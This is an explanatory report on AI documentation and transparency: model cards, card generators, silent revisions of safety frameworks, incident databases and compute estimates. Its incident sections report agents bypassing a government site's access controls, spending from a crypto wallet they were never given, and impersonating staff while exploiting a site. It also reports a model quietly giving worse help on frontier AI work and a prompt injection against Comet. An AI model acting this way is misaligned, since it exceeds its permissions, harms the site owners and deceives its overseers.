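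Developers also disagree about whether documentation raises or lowers their legal risk. Some avoided describing appropriate uses because they feared becoming responsible for misuse, while others added disclaimers to escape responsibility. A specific warning should be more useful to readers than a general disclaimer, whatever its legal effect.

Security is another reason to leave details out, and it matters more for the most capable models, though the interviewees did not mention it. Some details would help an attacker, such as prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, flaws the developer has not yet fixed, and correct answers to test questions about making weapons. A developer can withhold these and still report which dangers it tested for, who ran the tests and when, and what they concluded. For example, readers of Anthropic's September 2026 card can understand its warning about chemical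 and biological weapons without seeing the model's answers.

The security argument is weaker for models that anyone can download. An attacker can search a private copy for weaknesses, but an ordinary user is unlikely to, so failing to disclose a known weakness mostly disadvantages the user.

The information most often missing from documentation on Hugging Face includes contact details, unsuitable uses and results for different groups. Little of it would help a competitor or an attacker. The interviews suggest that developers leave it out for simpler reasons than secrecy or safety, such as a lack of interested readers, uncertainty about how to run the tests and reluctance to advertise faults.

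### Prompting developers and generating cards automatically

Better tools might help with some of these problems. Bhat and colleagues built one called DocML, which adds a panel to the notebook software many data scientists use to write code. The panel lists the sections of a model card, explains what belongs in each and links to good examples. It also warns users about empty sections before they export the card.

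Sixteen people tried to improve and update a deliberately poor model card, eight with the DocML tool and eight without. Three people in the DocML group added something about ethics, such as the model's use of race as an input, and nobody in the other group did. With groups this small, all three would be in the DocML group by chance one time in ten. The researchers had also planted three inconsistencies between the card and the code. The DocML group corrected nine of a possible 24 and the other group corrected ten, so the tool did not make people better at spotting errors. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory is a poor place to test such prompts, because they had just told every participant about model cards. A fairer test would follow developers for months under ordinary deadlines.

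Liu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards*, built CardGen, a program that uses a language model to write model cards. It answers 31 questions about a model from the model's research paper and the description in its code repository. For each question, a language model picks the sections of these documents that probably contain the answer and drafts a guess. The program searches those sections for passages that resemble the guess, and a language model writes the final answer from those passages.

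Human raters compared CardGen's cards with cards written by people. With the language model Claude 3 Opus, CardGen scored 7.28 for completeness and 6.56 for accuracy, while the human-written cards scored 1.92 and 6.66. With the weaker GPT-3.5, CardGen's accuracy fell to 4.51. All the language models invented some facts or references. Liu and colleagues also warn that a generated card can repeat exaggerated claims from the original paper, which matters because the model's developers often wrote that paper.

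A newer generator, MCGenie, had fewer obvious problems. Toma and colleagues used it to write new cards for their 48 models from papers and other files, then used a jury of AI models to check each section against the files it cited. The jury found no errors in 26 of the cards and between one and three faulty sections in each of the others. Most of the errors misreported a source, but about 23% were plausible statements with nothing to support them. Readers would have trouble telling an invented detail about training data, for example, from a real one.

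MCGenie was good at recovering facts that developers had published elsewhere. Twenty of the original cards did not explain how the developer had prepared the training data, compared with only seven of the generated cards. But intersectional results were missing from 44 of the original cards and 41 of the generated ones, because a program cannot extract test results from papers that do not contain them. The same limit applies to closed commercial models, whose developers may have published no paper or code.

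AdaQE-CG, the generator that Zhang and colleagues built, works around missing information in a risky way. It first queries the paper repeatedly, rewording each question until the answer seems complete or further attempts add little. If an entry is still empty, it writes one based on good cards for similar models. Its designers intended it to borrow only more general material, such as limitations and intended uses, and not details specific to one model, such as the developer's name.

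Two AI judges rated the resulting model cards slightly above human-written ones, but two groups of human raters preferred the human-written cards, by 3.98 to 3.74 and by 3.50 to 3.32 on a five-point scale. The entries borrowed from other models' cards are the main concern for anyone who relies on a card. Similar models often have similar weaknesses, so a borrowed warning may be worth investigating, but it is not evidence that anyone tested this model. In one example in the paper, the program filled in a coding model's licence by borrowing from other cards. The guess may well be correct, but a company that wants to build a product on the model needs to know what its developer permits.

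## Can a reader tell when a developer changes what it has published?

Even a complete and accurate system card describes a product as it stood on one day. A reader can rely on it later only if nothing important has changed or the developer has reported the changes. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 disclosed that the model would, without telling users, give less effective help with building frontier language models. Willison (2026) recorded on a software blog that, after an outcry in June 2026, the company apologised and announced that it would pass such requests to another model and show the user each time. A reader of only the original card would then have misunderstood how the product handled these requests.

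A developer can also change the model itself. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Google first answered questions by pointing to its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro, and later said it had run further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the newer model. If so, users spent a week on a new model while the published evaluations covered the previous one.

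Outsiders can detect some changes by testing a product repeatedly. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) introduced AI Watchman, a system that uses more than 400 social issues to track what language models refuse to discuss. But tests of a current model cannot reveal that a company has changed its plans for a future one, so readers depend on what the company publishes about those plans.

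### Safety frameworks as published commitments

Developers set out many of these plans in safety frameworks. A framework lists the dangerous abilities a developer will test for, the results that would count as crossing a threshold, and what the developer will do if a model crosses one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that have published a framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later.

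Developers have good reasons to revise these documents, since a threshold that seemed sensible in 2023 may turn out to measure the wrong thing. Anthropic calls its framework a "living document" in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which lists nine versions since September 2023. But a revision can also make a promise easier to keep. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that xAI changed "would" in its February 2025 draft to "may" in the August version. They note that a company might loosen its public wording while its internal practice stays the same or improves. Without a changelog that gives reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or backed away from a commitment.

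### The silent revision rate

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how much of this change developers report. Zhu collected 43 versions of the twelve companies' frameworks and whatever the companies published to explain each revision. Seven companies had issued at least two labelled versions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 instances of commitments, meaning statements that the company will, intends to or may do something.

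A change is material if it alters a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a test result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but renumbering a section is not. For each material change, Zhu asked what someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn, and assigned one of three codes:

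- Announced, if the reader would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Meta, for example, stated in its changelog that the response to a "high" risk result had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".
- Partially announced, if the account identifies the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not what happened to it. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and changed this to every twelve. Its changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence".
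- Silent, if the account does not point to the change at all. OpenAI had promised to continue enabling outside researchers and governments to examine its models. In the next version only a discretionary clause about third-party evaluation remained, and none of the twelve items in the changelog mentions this.

Let A, P and S be the numbers of announced, partially announced and silent changes, and let M be their total. Then:

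Strict silent revision rate = (S + P) / M

Lenient silent revision rate = S / M

Suppose a company makes 50 material changes. It fully announces 18, partially announces 17 and doesn't announce 15. The strict rate of unannounced changes includes the partially announced ones, so it is (15 + 17) / 50, or 64%, and the lenient rate is 15 / 50, or 30%.

The study's main results cover the eight of twelve revisions that came with an account, which contained 392 material changes. A reader who trusts the account and reads nothing else would miss 64% of these changes (the strict rate; 95% confidence interval 59% to 69%). The lenient rate of 30% (26% to 35%) is closer to what a more diligent reader would miss. For example, such a reader who saw Microsoft's note about its "update cadence" could look up both versions and find the difference in a few minutes.

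Neither rate includes xAI, which has no score because it published no account of any of its four revisions. Counting the 88 material changes in those revisions as silent would raise the strict rate to about 71% and the lenient rate to about 43%.

### Which changes go unreported?

Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. This figure leaves out 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. If new commitments are counted as changes that strengthen a framework, the share falls to slightly under half.

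Developers also reported weakenings less clearly than strengthenings. Under the strict definition, 70% of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). Under the lenient definition, the shares were almost equal, at 33% and 30%. Developers therefore pointed to weakened commitments about as often as to strengthened ones, but were less likely to make clear which way the commitment had changed. For example, when Google DeepMind removed the figure "2x" from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, it announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

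The strict difference appeared in seven of the eight revisions, but four of those seven had four or fewer strengthenings to compare. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide bad news. Changelog writers may just be more eager to describe what they have added.

Anthropic has explained some changes to its safety commitments but not others. In 2023 it committed to pausing development or delaying release whenever its safety measures fell behind its models. In the 2024 version it promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and Zhu found no mention of this change in the company's account. When Anthropic dropped its remaining unilateral commitment to pause in February 2026, it explained the decision at length, arguing that if one developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. But in that explanation it did not mention that it had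 also dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

### Redlines, changelogs and posts

Zhu sorted 19 revisions by the kind of description that came with them. The rate for changelogs is based on the five changelog revisions that Zhu traced in full, and the rate for posts is based on the three post revisions traced in full.

| Form of account | What the reader gets | Revisions | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
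|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redline | The new text with every edit marked | 5, all by Anthropic | 0% by definition | 0% by definition |
| Itemised changelog | A list of separate changes | 6 | 61% | 29% |
| Narrative post | A description of the revision in prose | 4 | 70% | 32% |
| None | Only the new text | 4, all by xAI | Undefined | Undefined |

The gap between changelogs and posts could easily be due to chance. Of the eight traced revisions, three are labelled narrative and five itemised. There are 56 ways to assign those labels, and 13% of them produce a gap at least as large as the observed one.

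Longer accounts were not reliably more informative. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words and had a strict rate of 67%, while Google DeepMind's account of its version 3.1 had 358 words and a rate of 48%. Zhu suggests that listing more items helps, because the strict rate tended to be lower where developers listed more (a rank correlation of −0.58). But the correlation shrinks to −0.13 when the number of items is divided by the number of changes the items had to cover. Microsoft and Google DeepMind each listed six items, but their strict rates were 86% and 48%.

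A redline should show every change, and Zhu checked this on one small Anthropic revision. The redline marked all five material changes, while the two prose notes published with it left two of them silent under the strict definition. However, Anthropic did not state the direction of those two changes in anything it published. By the standard Zhu applied to changelogs, they would count as partially announced, so the redline's score of zero silent changes overstates how well redlines disclose changes. Readers also have to separate important edits from trivial ones, and six of the 15 marked passages in this redline were editorial. A major revision would take far longer to work through. Anthropic links to redlines beside recent versions of its policy but did not publish one for version 3.0, its largest revision.

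### How reliable are the figures?

The study's main weakness is that only its author checked the coding by hand. A Claude model helped with the first pass, and Zhu, who had written the rules and had a hypothesis about the result, settled the disputed cases. Other runs and other Claude models then repeated some or all of the work. Anthropic makes these models and is one of the companies studied, so a check by other people or by another company's models would be more convincing.

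Two of the models coded a sample of 50 items from scratch. They agreed closely with Zhu about which changes were material. On whether a change was announced, partially announced or silent, their chance-corrected agreement was about 0.6 (1 is perfect), below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were between announced and partially announced. The strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55% under the models' codes and 58% under Zhu's, so the broad result does not depend on one coder.

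When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases and refined the coding, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The confidence intervals do not account for uncertainty about how to code the cases.

The results also depend on whether changes to a framework are counted by requirement or by section. If a company loosens three related requirements in one section and its changelog clearly reports only one, counting by requirement gives two silent changes out of three. Counting by section gives none, because Zhu treats a section as announced if any change in it is announced. At section level, the strict rate falls to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. The higher figures are more useful for checking a particular promise, while the lower ones are enough for deciding which parts of a document to reread.

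Eight revisions by six companies are also a small sample for general claims about the industry. Without a comparison with other fields, we can't tell whether 64% is unusual for documents of this kind. The individual examples are stronger evidence than the averages because Zhu published both versions of each text, so anyone can compare them.

### Outside monitors

Readers can tell what a developer has changed if someone has kept the old text, even if the developer doesn't publish a comparison. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' conduct and campaigns on it, runs a site called Watchtower that logs edits to the companies' policies, including unannounced ones. Since November 2025, Open Terms Archive has checked 56 documents from 12 generative AI services twice a day.

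Saving copies often matters because developers sometimes replace a file without changing its version number. Zhu found nine such replacements. Most were trivial, such as corrected spelling, but in March 2025 Meta deleted "match or" from the scope of its framework, so that it covered only models that exceed the most capable existing ones.

Old versions also let outsiders compare a company's conduct with its earlier promises. In August 2025 xAI set a rule against deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and that the company argued the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. In June 2026 xAI replaced the number with a general statement about acceptable risk, without publishing an account of the change. Someone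 who reads only the current framework will not learn that the limit existed.

The Midas Project's logs are easier to verify than its judgements, because an archive can establish what a company promised, but someone still has to decide what the promise required. The group accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods. In September 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported another of the group's complaints, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing.

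### Should developers have to list every change?

California and the European Union already require developers to explain revisions to their frameworks, but Zhu argues that an explanation can satisfy these rules without identifying the commitments that changed. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text.

Publishing a redline and a list of material changes, with the reason for each, would take little work compared with revising the framework. Software can produce the redline automatically, and the staff who made the changes should know why they made them. A developer could still leave a change off the list by deciding that it was not material, or describe a weakening as a clarification. Outsiders could catch both by checking the list against the redline, while most readers could read the list instead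 of every edit.

The duty to announce each weakened promise might also lead companies to make fewer promises, or to word them so vaguely that they never need changing. Regulators could limit this by specifying the minimum a framework must contain, but a list of changes alone would not limit it.

A list also would not prevent a company from weakening its commitments, which Gallagher regards as a serious gap in current law. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by a research centre on AI governance, takes a more favourable view of companies that weaken commitments openly. It argues that being honest about constraints is better than leaving commitments in place that a company will not follow. GovAI also worries that other developers will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse. Readers need to know that a commitment has changed before they can debate whether the change was justified.

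A useful rule would also have to cover commitments that move between documents. Anthropic moved its security-audit commitments from its main framework to a separate compliance document, and Zhu found that Anthropic's account of the revision never connected the two. The compliance document's own changelog covers four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three, so readers cannot check the changelog against them.

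## How do outsiders document AI systems they did not build?

Documenting a company's AI products is harder than saving old copies of its policies. An outsider has to learn that a system exists, gather scattered facts about it and decide what to write where the developer has published nothing. Several groups do this work, recording what AI products depend on, how people tested them and what went wrong after release.

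### Ecosystem Graphs

Bommasani and colleagues call every dataset, model and application an "asset" and give each one an ecosystem card. All cards have fields for the asset's name, maker, date, licence, intended and prohibited uses, and the other assets it depends on. Cards for each type of asset also have fields specific to that type.

| Card | Examples of its own fields |
|---|---|
| Dataset | What the creators included and excluded, a sample of the contents, a link to the datasheet |
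| Model | Training time, hardware and carbon emissions, a link to the model card |
| Application | Terms of service, number and location of users, known failures |

A contributor starts with the asset's announcement, usually a research paper or a press release. News articles and investors' lists of start-ups help with commercial products, which often have no paper. For each field, the contributor enters a value and a note on its source. If the developer has published a model card, the ecosystem card links to it instead of repeating it.

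The card for OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, gives the model's size as 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI's original paper did not name the training hardware, so the researchers had to find that elsewhere. The carbon emissions figure, 552 tonnes, is an estimate that did not come from OpenAI. The card also mistakenly lists 3,640 petaflop/s-days under "training time", though that unit measures computing work, not time.

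An asset's dependencies are the assets needed to build it, and they link the separate cards into a graph. Stable Diffusion's dependencies include the dataset LAION-5B, and those of the editing tool Stable Diffusion Reimagine include Stable Diffusion. Contributors record only what an asset depends on, and a program can follow the links backward to find the assets that depend on it. This suits outsiders because a product's announcement may name the model behind it, whereas new products keep appearing long after the model's release.

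A model card cannot list products that appear after the developer writes it, but a reader can count them in the graph. On 16 March 2023 the graph held 64 datasets, 128 models and 70 applications from 63 organisations, with 356 dependencies. Meta, Microsoft, Stanford, Tsinghua and Yandex had all used The Pile, a text dataset from the research group EleutherAI, to train models. Products in many industries depended on the ChatGPT API. Some dependencies were indirect. Microsoft Word included Microsoft 365 Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, so a fault in GPT-4 could affect Word users who did not know they were relying on it.

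Any such count is a minimum, since it misses products whose makers do not name their model. The researchers also deliberately left out most assets. Hugging Face alone had more than 150,000 models at the time, so they included only assets that seemed prominent, influential or typical of a class. They admit that these criteria are "imprecise and subjective".

Bommasani and colleagues compare the graph with the records of the car industry. When a supplier ships a bad batch of brakes, the US road safety regulator can have every car with those brakes recalled. When several makes of car fail in the same way, investigators can trace the fault to a shared part. If someone discovered that an attacker had tampered with LAION-5B, the graph would help identify the products at risk, but no comparable regulator existed to make anyone warn the people who built or used those products.

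The graph also goes out of date quickly. Anthropic's Claude and Google's PaLM changed from closed to limited access while the team was documenting them, and the researchers expected to need volunteers and company representatives to keep it current. The team stores the cards on GitHub, which keeps every past version of a file, so readers can check when an entry was last edited. The 2023 counts are useful as history and as an illustration of the method, but not as a description of the current market.

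### The AI Agent Index

A record of fewer systems can describe each one in more detail. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with limited human involvement. Its criteria for inclusion were narrower than those of the first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used language models to find 95 candidates, then kept those that could plan and act on general tasks, were open to the public, and had either a large following or a prominent developer.

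The team then filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all, from public documents, websites and demonstrations. The same researcher filled in a given field for all 30 agents, and a second person reviewed every answer. The companies had four weeks to send corrections, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields (17%). They found none for 56% of the 240 fields about safety, evaluation and social impact. For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer had disclosed no results from internal safety tests. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI each had information in one.

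A company may have tested its agent even if the index shows no testing, because the researchers did not test the agents themselves or see private records. They write "none found" when they find nothing and "none" when they have confirmed that nothing exists. Ecosystem Graphs uses "none" for both cases, so merging the two records without checking the definitions will introduce errors.

Almost all the agents ran on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. An agent's developer might point to the underlying model's system card, but the agent's safety also depends on the tools and permissions the developer adds. Outsiders make mistakes too. Staufer and colleagues name four agents with their own system cards, but elsewhere in the same paper they describe ChatGPT Agent as one of only two. Readers can settle such questions because the researchers archived the web pages they used.

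The entry for Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, includes facts that a developer would have little reason to advertise. The researchers found no safety evaluation or outside test of Comet, although it was among the most autonomous agents in the index. They also found that security researchers had shown how a malicious web page could slip commands to it, and that Amazon had threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent.

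The index describes agents as they were on 31 December 2025, so someone choosing between products a year later would have to check every answer again.

### Evaluation Cards

Test results are even more scattered than facts about products, because developers publish them in system cards, papers and blog posts, while other groups publish their own on leaderboards. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collects about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, or standard tests.

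Software does most of the documenting. It takes results from a public repository, benchmark descriptions from another project, and model details from public catalogues. It then matches names, because the same model may appear as "gpt-4" in one source and "OpenAI GPT-4" in another. It also places each score in a hierarchy of up to five levels, from a family of benchmarks down to the exact measure. For example, a reader who sees that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH can find out that the figure is its accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500, in results from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

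The cards flag four things about a result: whether anyone could repeat the test, how fully the benchmark's documentation covers a list of 28 items, who reported the score, and whether scores from different sources agree. The default view, intended for regulators and other non-specialists, gives a plain sentence, such as a warning that there is no record of how the testers prompted the model. Researchers can switch to a view that lists each missing setting.

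Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. The most common omissions were the maximum answer length and the "temperature", which controls how random the answers are. On 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both outsiders and developers had reported, outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average and developers gave none.

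Independent confirmation was also rare. For 98.2% of the pairs, only one party had reported a result. In 181 groups of results, several organisations had reported the same measure, and in 94 of those groups the scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold. Some of these differences may come from different test settings, but nobody can tell without knowing the settings.

The median benchmark had documentation for only 10.7% of the items on the list. This low figure probably reflects gaps in the collection as well as gaps in what people published, because the software had matching descriptions for just 211 of the 635 benchmarks.

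### Incident databases

These records all describe systems mainly as their makers or testers present them. The AI Incident Database instead collects cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a report, often a news article, which editors then add and label. Several reports may concern one incident. The database held 6,173 reports by May 2026, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), and its incident numbers had reached 1,828 by mid-November.

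The editors added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. Atherton (2026) sorted them by theme in *AI Incident Roundup*. The largest groups were scams and impersonation (27), political influence (25), errors in legal filings and other formal records (19), and accidents with robots and vehicles (18). Many titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly" because the editors usually rely on what others have published.

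These numbers do not measure how often each kind of harm occurs. Of the 25 political incidents, 14 concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of fake videos around an election there and then searched the local press for earlier ones. The search made Kosovo look like a world centre of AI-generated propaganda, but it also preserved cases that the international press had largely ignored. Other incidents were years old when the editors added them, including a scam that the database dates to 2020. Atherton counted 108 new incidents for the three months to January in an earlier roundup. The increase since then could therefore come from more harm, more reporting or more hours of editing.

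Trends over several years have the same problem. Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that reports of incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a separate monitor that gathers incidents and "hazards" from news articles. It lists about 19,565 of them, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database, and includes events such as a lawsuit over training data. By its count, media coverage of incidents has grown but has fallen as a share of all AI news. A reader could therefore support an alarming or a reassuring claim, depending on which database they chose.

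### OpenAI's reports about its own agents

News reports cover harm that somebody outside the company noticed. When an agent misbehaves in a company's internal tests, there may be no victim who knows what happened. OpenAI set up a public page for such cases after the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, which involved OpenAI's agents. In *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, Forlini (2026) reported that the company published six cases in September, the first under a new disclosure framework. By 16 October the page listed 19, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

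In one case, an OpenAI agent bypassed the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, an agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and made a payment from it to finish a task. The agents' written reasoning included doubts about whether these actions were ethical or permitted, followed in the second case by the argument that the money was "effectively abandoned". OpenAI also disclosed that the AI model grading the hospital task had marked some of the resulting answers as correct. Rewarding such behaviour in training can make an agent more likely to repeat it.

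No journalist could have found the reasoning or the grades without OpenAI's help, so the company's reports are more useful than news stories to researchers who study why agents misbehave. They are less useful for judging how common the problem is, because OpenAI decides which cases to publish. Readers cannot tell whether the 19 cases it published are nearly all of them or a small selection. OpenAI did not name the government website, and it did not immediately answer when *Fortune* asked. Most of the incidents date from May or June, and even OpenAI took months to notice them or make them public.

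People affected by an AI system may be able to document what it did without knowing which system it was. In late October 2026, agents run by the safety-testing firm Trajectory Labs tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated Epoch AI's staff. Epoch AI described this in a public report, which became Incident 1828 in the AI Incident Database. It could say what had happened on its own site, but it did not name the models or their developers because it had not verified which ones were involved.

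Researchers would learn most about an incident from accounts by both the developer and the affected organisation. A developer has little reason to publish its account when the organisation has not noticed anything, which is one argument for laws that require developers to report serious incidents.

### Estimating training compute

Outsiders can sometimes work out a fact that a developer has withheld. The usual example is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a typical language model:

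Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words that the model processes. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

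The same formula can also estimate the number of training tokens from compute. The 3,640 petaflop/s-days on GPT-3's ecosystem card equal about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. Dividing that by six times the model's 175 billion parameters gives roughly 300 billion training tokens.

The estimate gets worse quickly when the inputs are guesses, because errors multiply. In the table, the assumed true values are 70 billion and 15 trillion, and a guess could be half or double the true value.

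| Inputs | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both known | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| Parameters guessed, tokens known | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 4 |
| Both guessed | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 16 |

If one guess is too high and the other too low, the errors partly cancel. But outsiders who underestimate a company's budget will probably guess too low on both.

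Estimating training compute from parameter and token counts can give the wrong answer even when the published counts are correct. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so using the total parameter count gives far too high an estimate. Later stages of training may add operations that the token count leaves out. An outsider who knows about the hardware can check the result by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed actually used and the training time. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 18 days, would perform about 6.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Developers often withhold these four figures as well.

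Epoch AI estimates the computation used to train many models. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* plots these estimates in a different colour from the figures that developers reported. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, warns that the estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30. Two guesses that are each too low by a factor of about 5.5 would produce an error that large when multiplied. Half the models are missing from the chart because nobody could produce even a rough figure, and most of these are among the most advanced.

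On 7 December 2026, Ritchie and colleagues at Our World in Data called on AI companies to publish the training compute of each model. They want to know how much of AI's recent progress comes from more computing and how much from better methods. Progress from more computing can go only as fast as companies build chip factories, data centres and power lines, while better methods face fewer such limits and could lead to much faster change. Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* had earlier asked researchers for the same information, partly for the same reason.

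Ritchie argues that companies already have their compute figures, because regulators require them, and could release them within a day. This is a good case for starting with compute, and rivals would learn little from the figures beyond what a company spent. The companies would still have to agree on what to count, such as whether to include failed runs and later stages of training, or the published totals would not be comparable.

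### Who pays for these records, and who uses them?

Most of these projects give their work away, which makes them hard to fund. McGregor (2026) reported in *Funding the AIID* that the AI Incident Database had more than 400,000 active users in 2025 and that heavy traffic raised its hosting costs that December. McGregor, who directs the organisation behind the database, thinks charitable foundations are poorly suited to funding routine maintenance. The database is therefore seeking sponsors among companies that sell AI governance, risk and compliance services.

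Sponsors get early access to data and "direct input into the development of the database". They do not build the systems in the database, so they have less reason than a developer to hide an incident. But they sell protection against AI risks, so they may benefit if those risks look large. The editors could reduce this concern by keeping sponsors out of decisions about which incidents to include.

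Outsiders are not always fully independent of developers. One of the five researchers who created Ecosystem Graphs worked at Anthropic, and one of the people behind Evaluation Cards acknowledges support from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Nothing suggests that these ties changed any entry. Readers can check any entry that links to a public source, which they can't do with most of a system card.

Researchers mainly gain data in a consistent format across many companies. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes how a team there uses language models to classify the AI Incident Database's entries by risk and severity, because there are now too many for people to review by hand. Benchmark researchers can use Evaluation Cards to find scores that disagree and investigate why. They can also see from the gaps which tests nobody outside the developer has repeated.

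Other readers usually want to know about one product. A company considering Comet can learn from the AI Agent Index that Perplexity has published no safety evaluation of it, and can ask for one before signing a contract. A passenger whose robotaxi drove into floodwater can check whether this has happened to others. A journalist or lawyer can follow the links to the original reports.

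## What changes when others set the questions and the developer answers them?

Outsiders often cannot find facts that a developer has never published, but they can ask for them through the fixed questions of a transparency report. Bommasani and colleagues proposed such reports for foundation models in February 2024, basing them on the reports that internet companies had published since 2010.

### Transparency reports on social media

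Google published the first of these reports in April 2010, giving the number of requests each country's government made in the second half of 2009 to remove content or obtain user data. The United States made 123 removal requests and 3,580 data requests, according to The Next Web's *Google Launches ‘Government Request Tool’ To Show Censorship Requests* (2010). Google (2010) also disclosed how many removal requests it had refused, but wrote that it could not yet give useful detail about how often it handed over user data.

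Few companies followed Google in publishing transparency reports until 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how widely the agency collected people's data. Six companies published them in 2012 and more than 60 did in 2015. Campaigners encouraged this by ranking companies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, for example, scored them on privacy and free speech, and Apple and WordPress advertised their good results.

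The early reports mostly covered government requests, so a company could publish one without criticising itself. Reports with figures on how companies enforced their own rules came later. The online marketplace Etsy published the first in 2015, according to the Trust and Safety Professional Association's *History of Transparency Reports*.

By 2021, 88 technology companies had published at least one report, but many did not continue. *Going dark*, an earlier review by the digital rights group Access Now, found that only 12 of 70 companies had published a report every year since their first. New voluntary reporting by the major platforms fell steeply after 2021. In September 2024, X removed all the reports it had released since 2011 under its previous owners, according to Access Now's *Ten years of tracking transparency* (2025). X also fell from first place to seventh in the index from Ranking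 Digital Rights, which scores companies on policies that affect human rights. The lower ranking could embarrass X, but Ranking Digital Rights had no power to make it restore the reports.

### Six design principles

Bommasani and colleagues drew six principles from the history of social media transparency reports. They thought these reports were already centralised and structured, and that the best ones explained their figures well. But the platforms chose what to report, used different formats and often did not explain how they calculated their figures. Model cards have some of the same faults.

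| Principle | Failing it answers | What an AI developer would do |
|---|---|---|
| Centralisation | Facts about one model are scattered across papers, posts and several cards | Publish one report, on its own site and wherever people can obtain the model |
| Structure | Model cards have open-ended questions that developers can half answer | Give a separate answer for each item, grouped under fixed headings |
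| Contextualisation | Readers misunderstand bare figures, such as a count of "users" | Explain what each figure means and what it assumes |
| Independent specification | Platforms report what makes them look good | Answer questions that outsiders chose |
| Standardisation | Readers cannot compare companies or combine their figures | Use the same items and format as every other developer |
| Stated methodology | Two companies can calculate the same statistic differently | Explain how it produced each figure |

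The proposal takes its questions from the 100 indicators of the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index. They cover the resources used to build a model (such as data, labour and computing), the model itself, and its distribution and use. A developer that wants to withhold an item should keep the heading, state that the information is unavailable and, if possible, explain why. Readers of a model card often cannot tell whether missing information was withheld deliberately or left out by mistake.

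More recent evidence supports letting outsiders choose the questions. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest companies for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. Of the companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. The sample left out several leading developers because they were not publicly traded.

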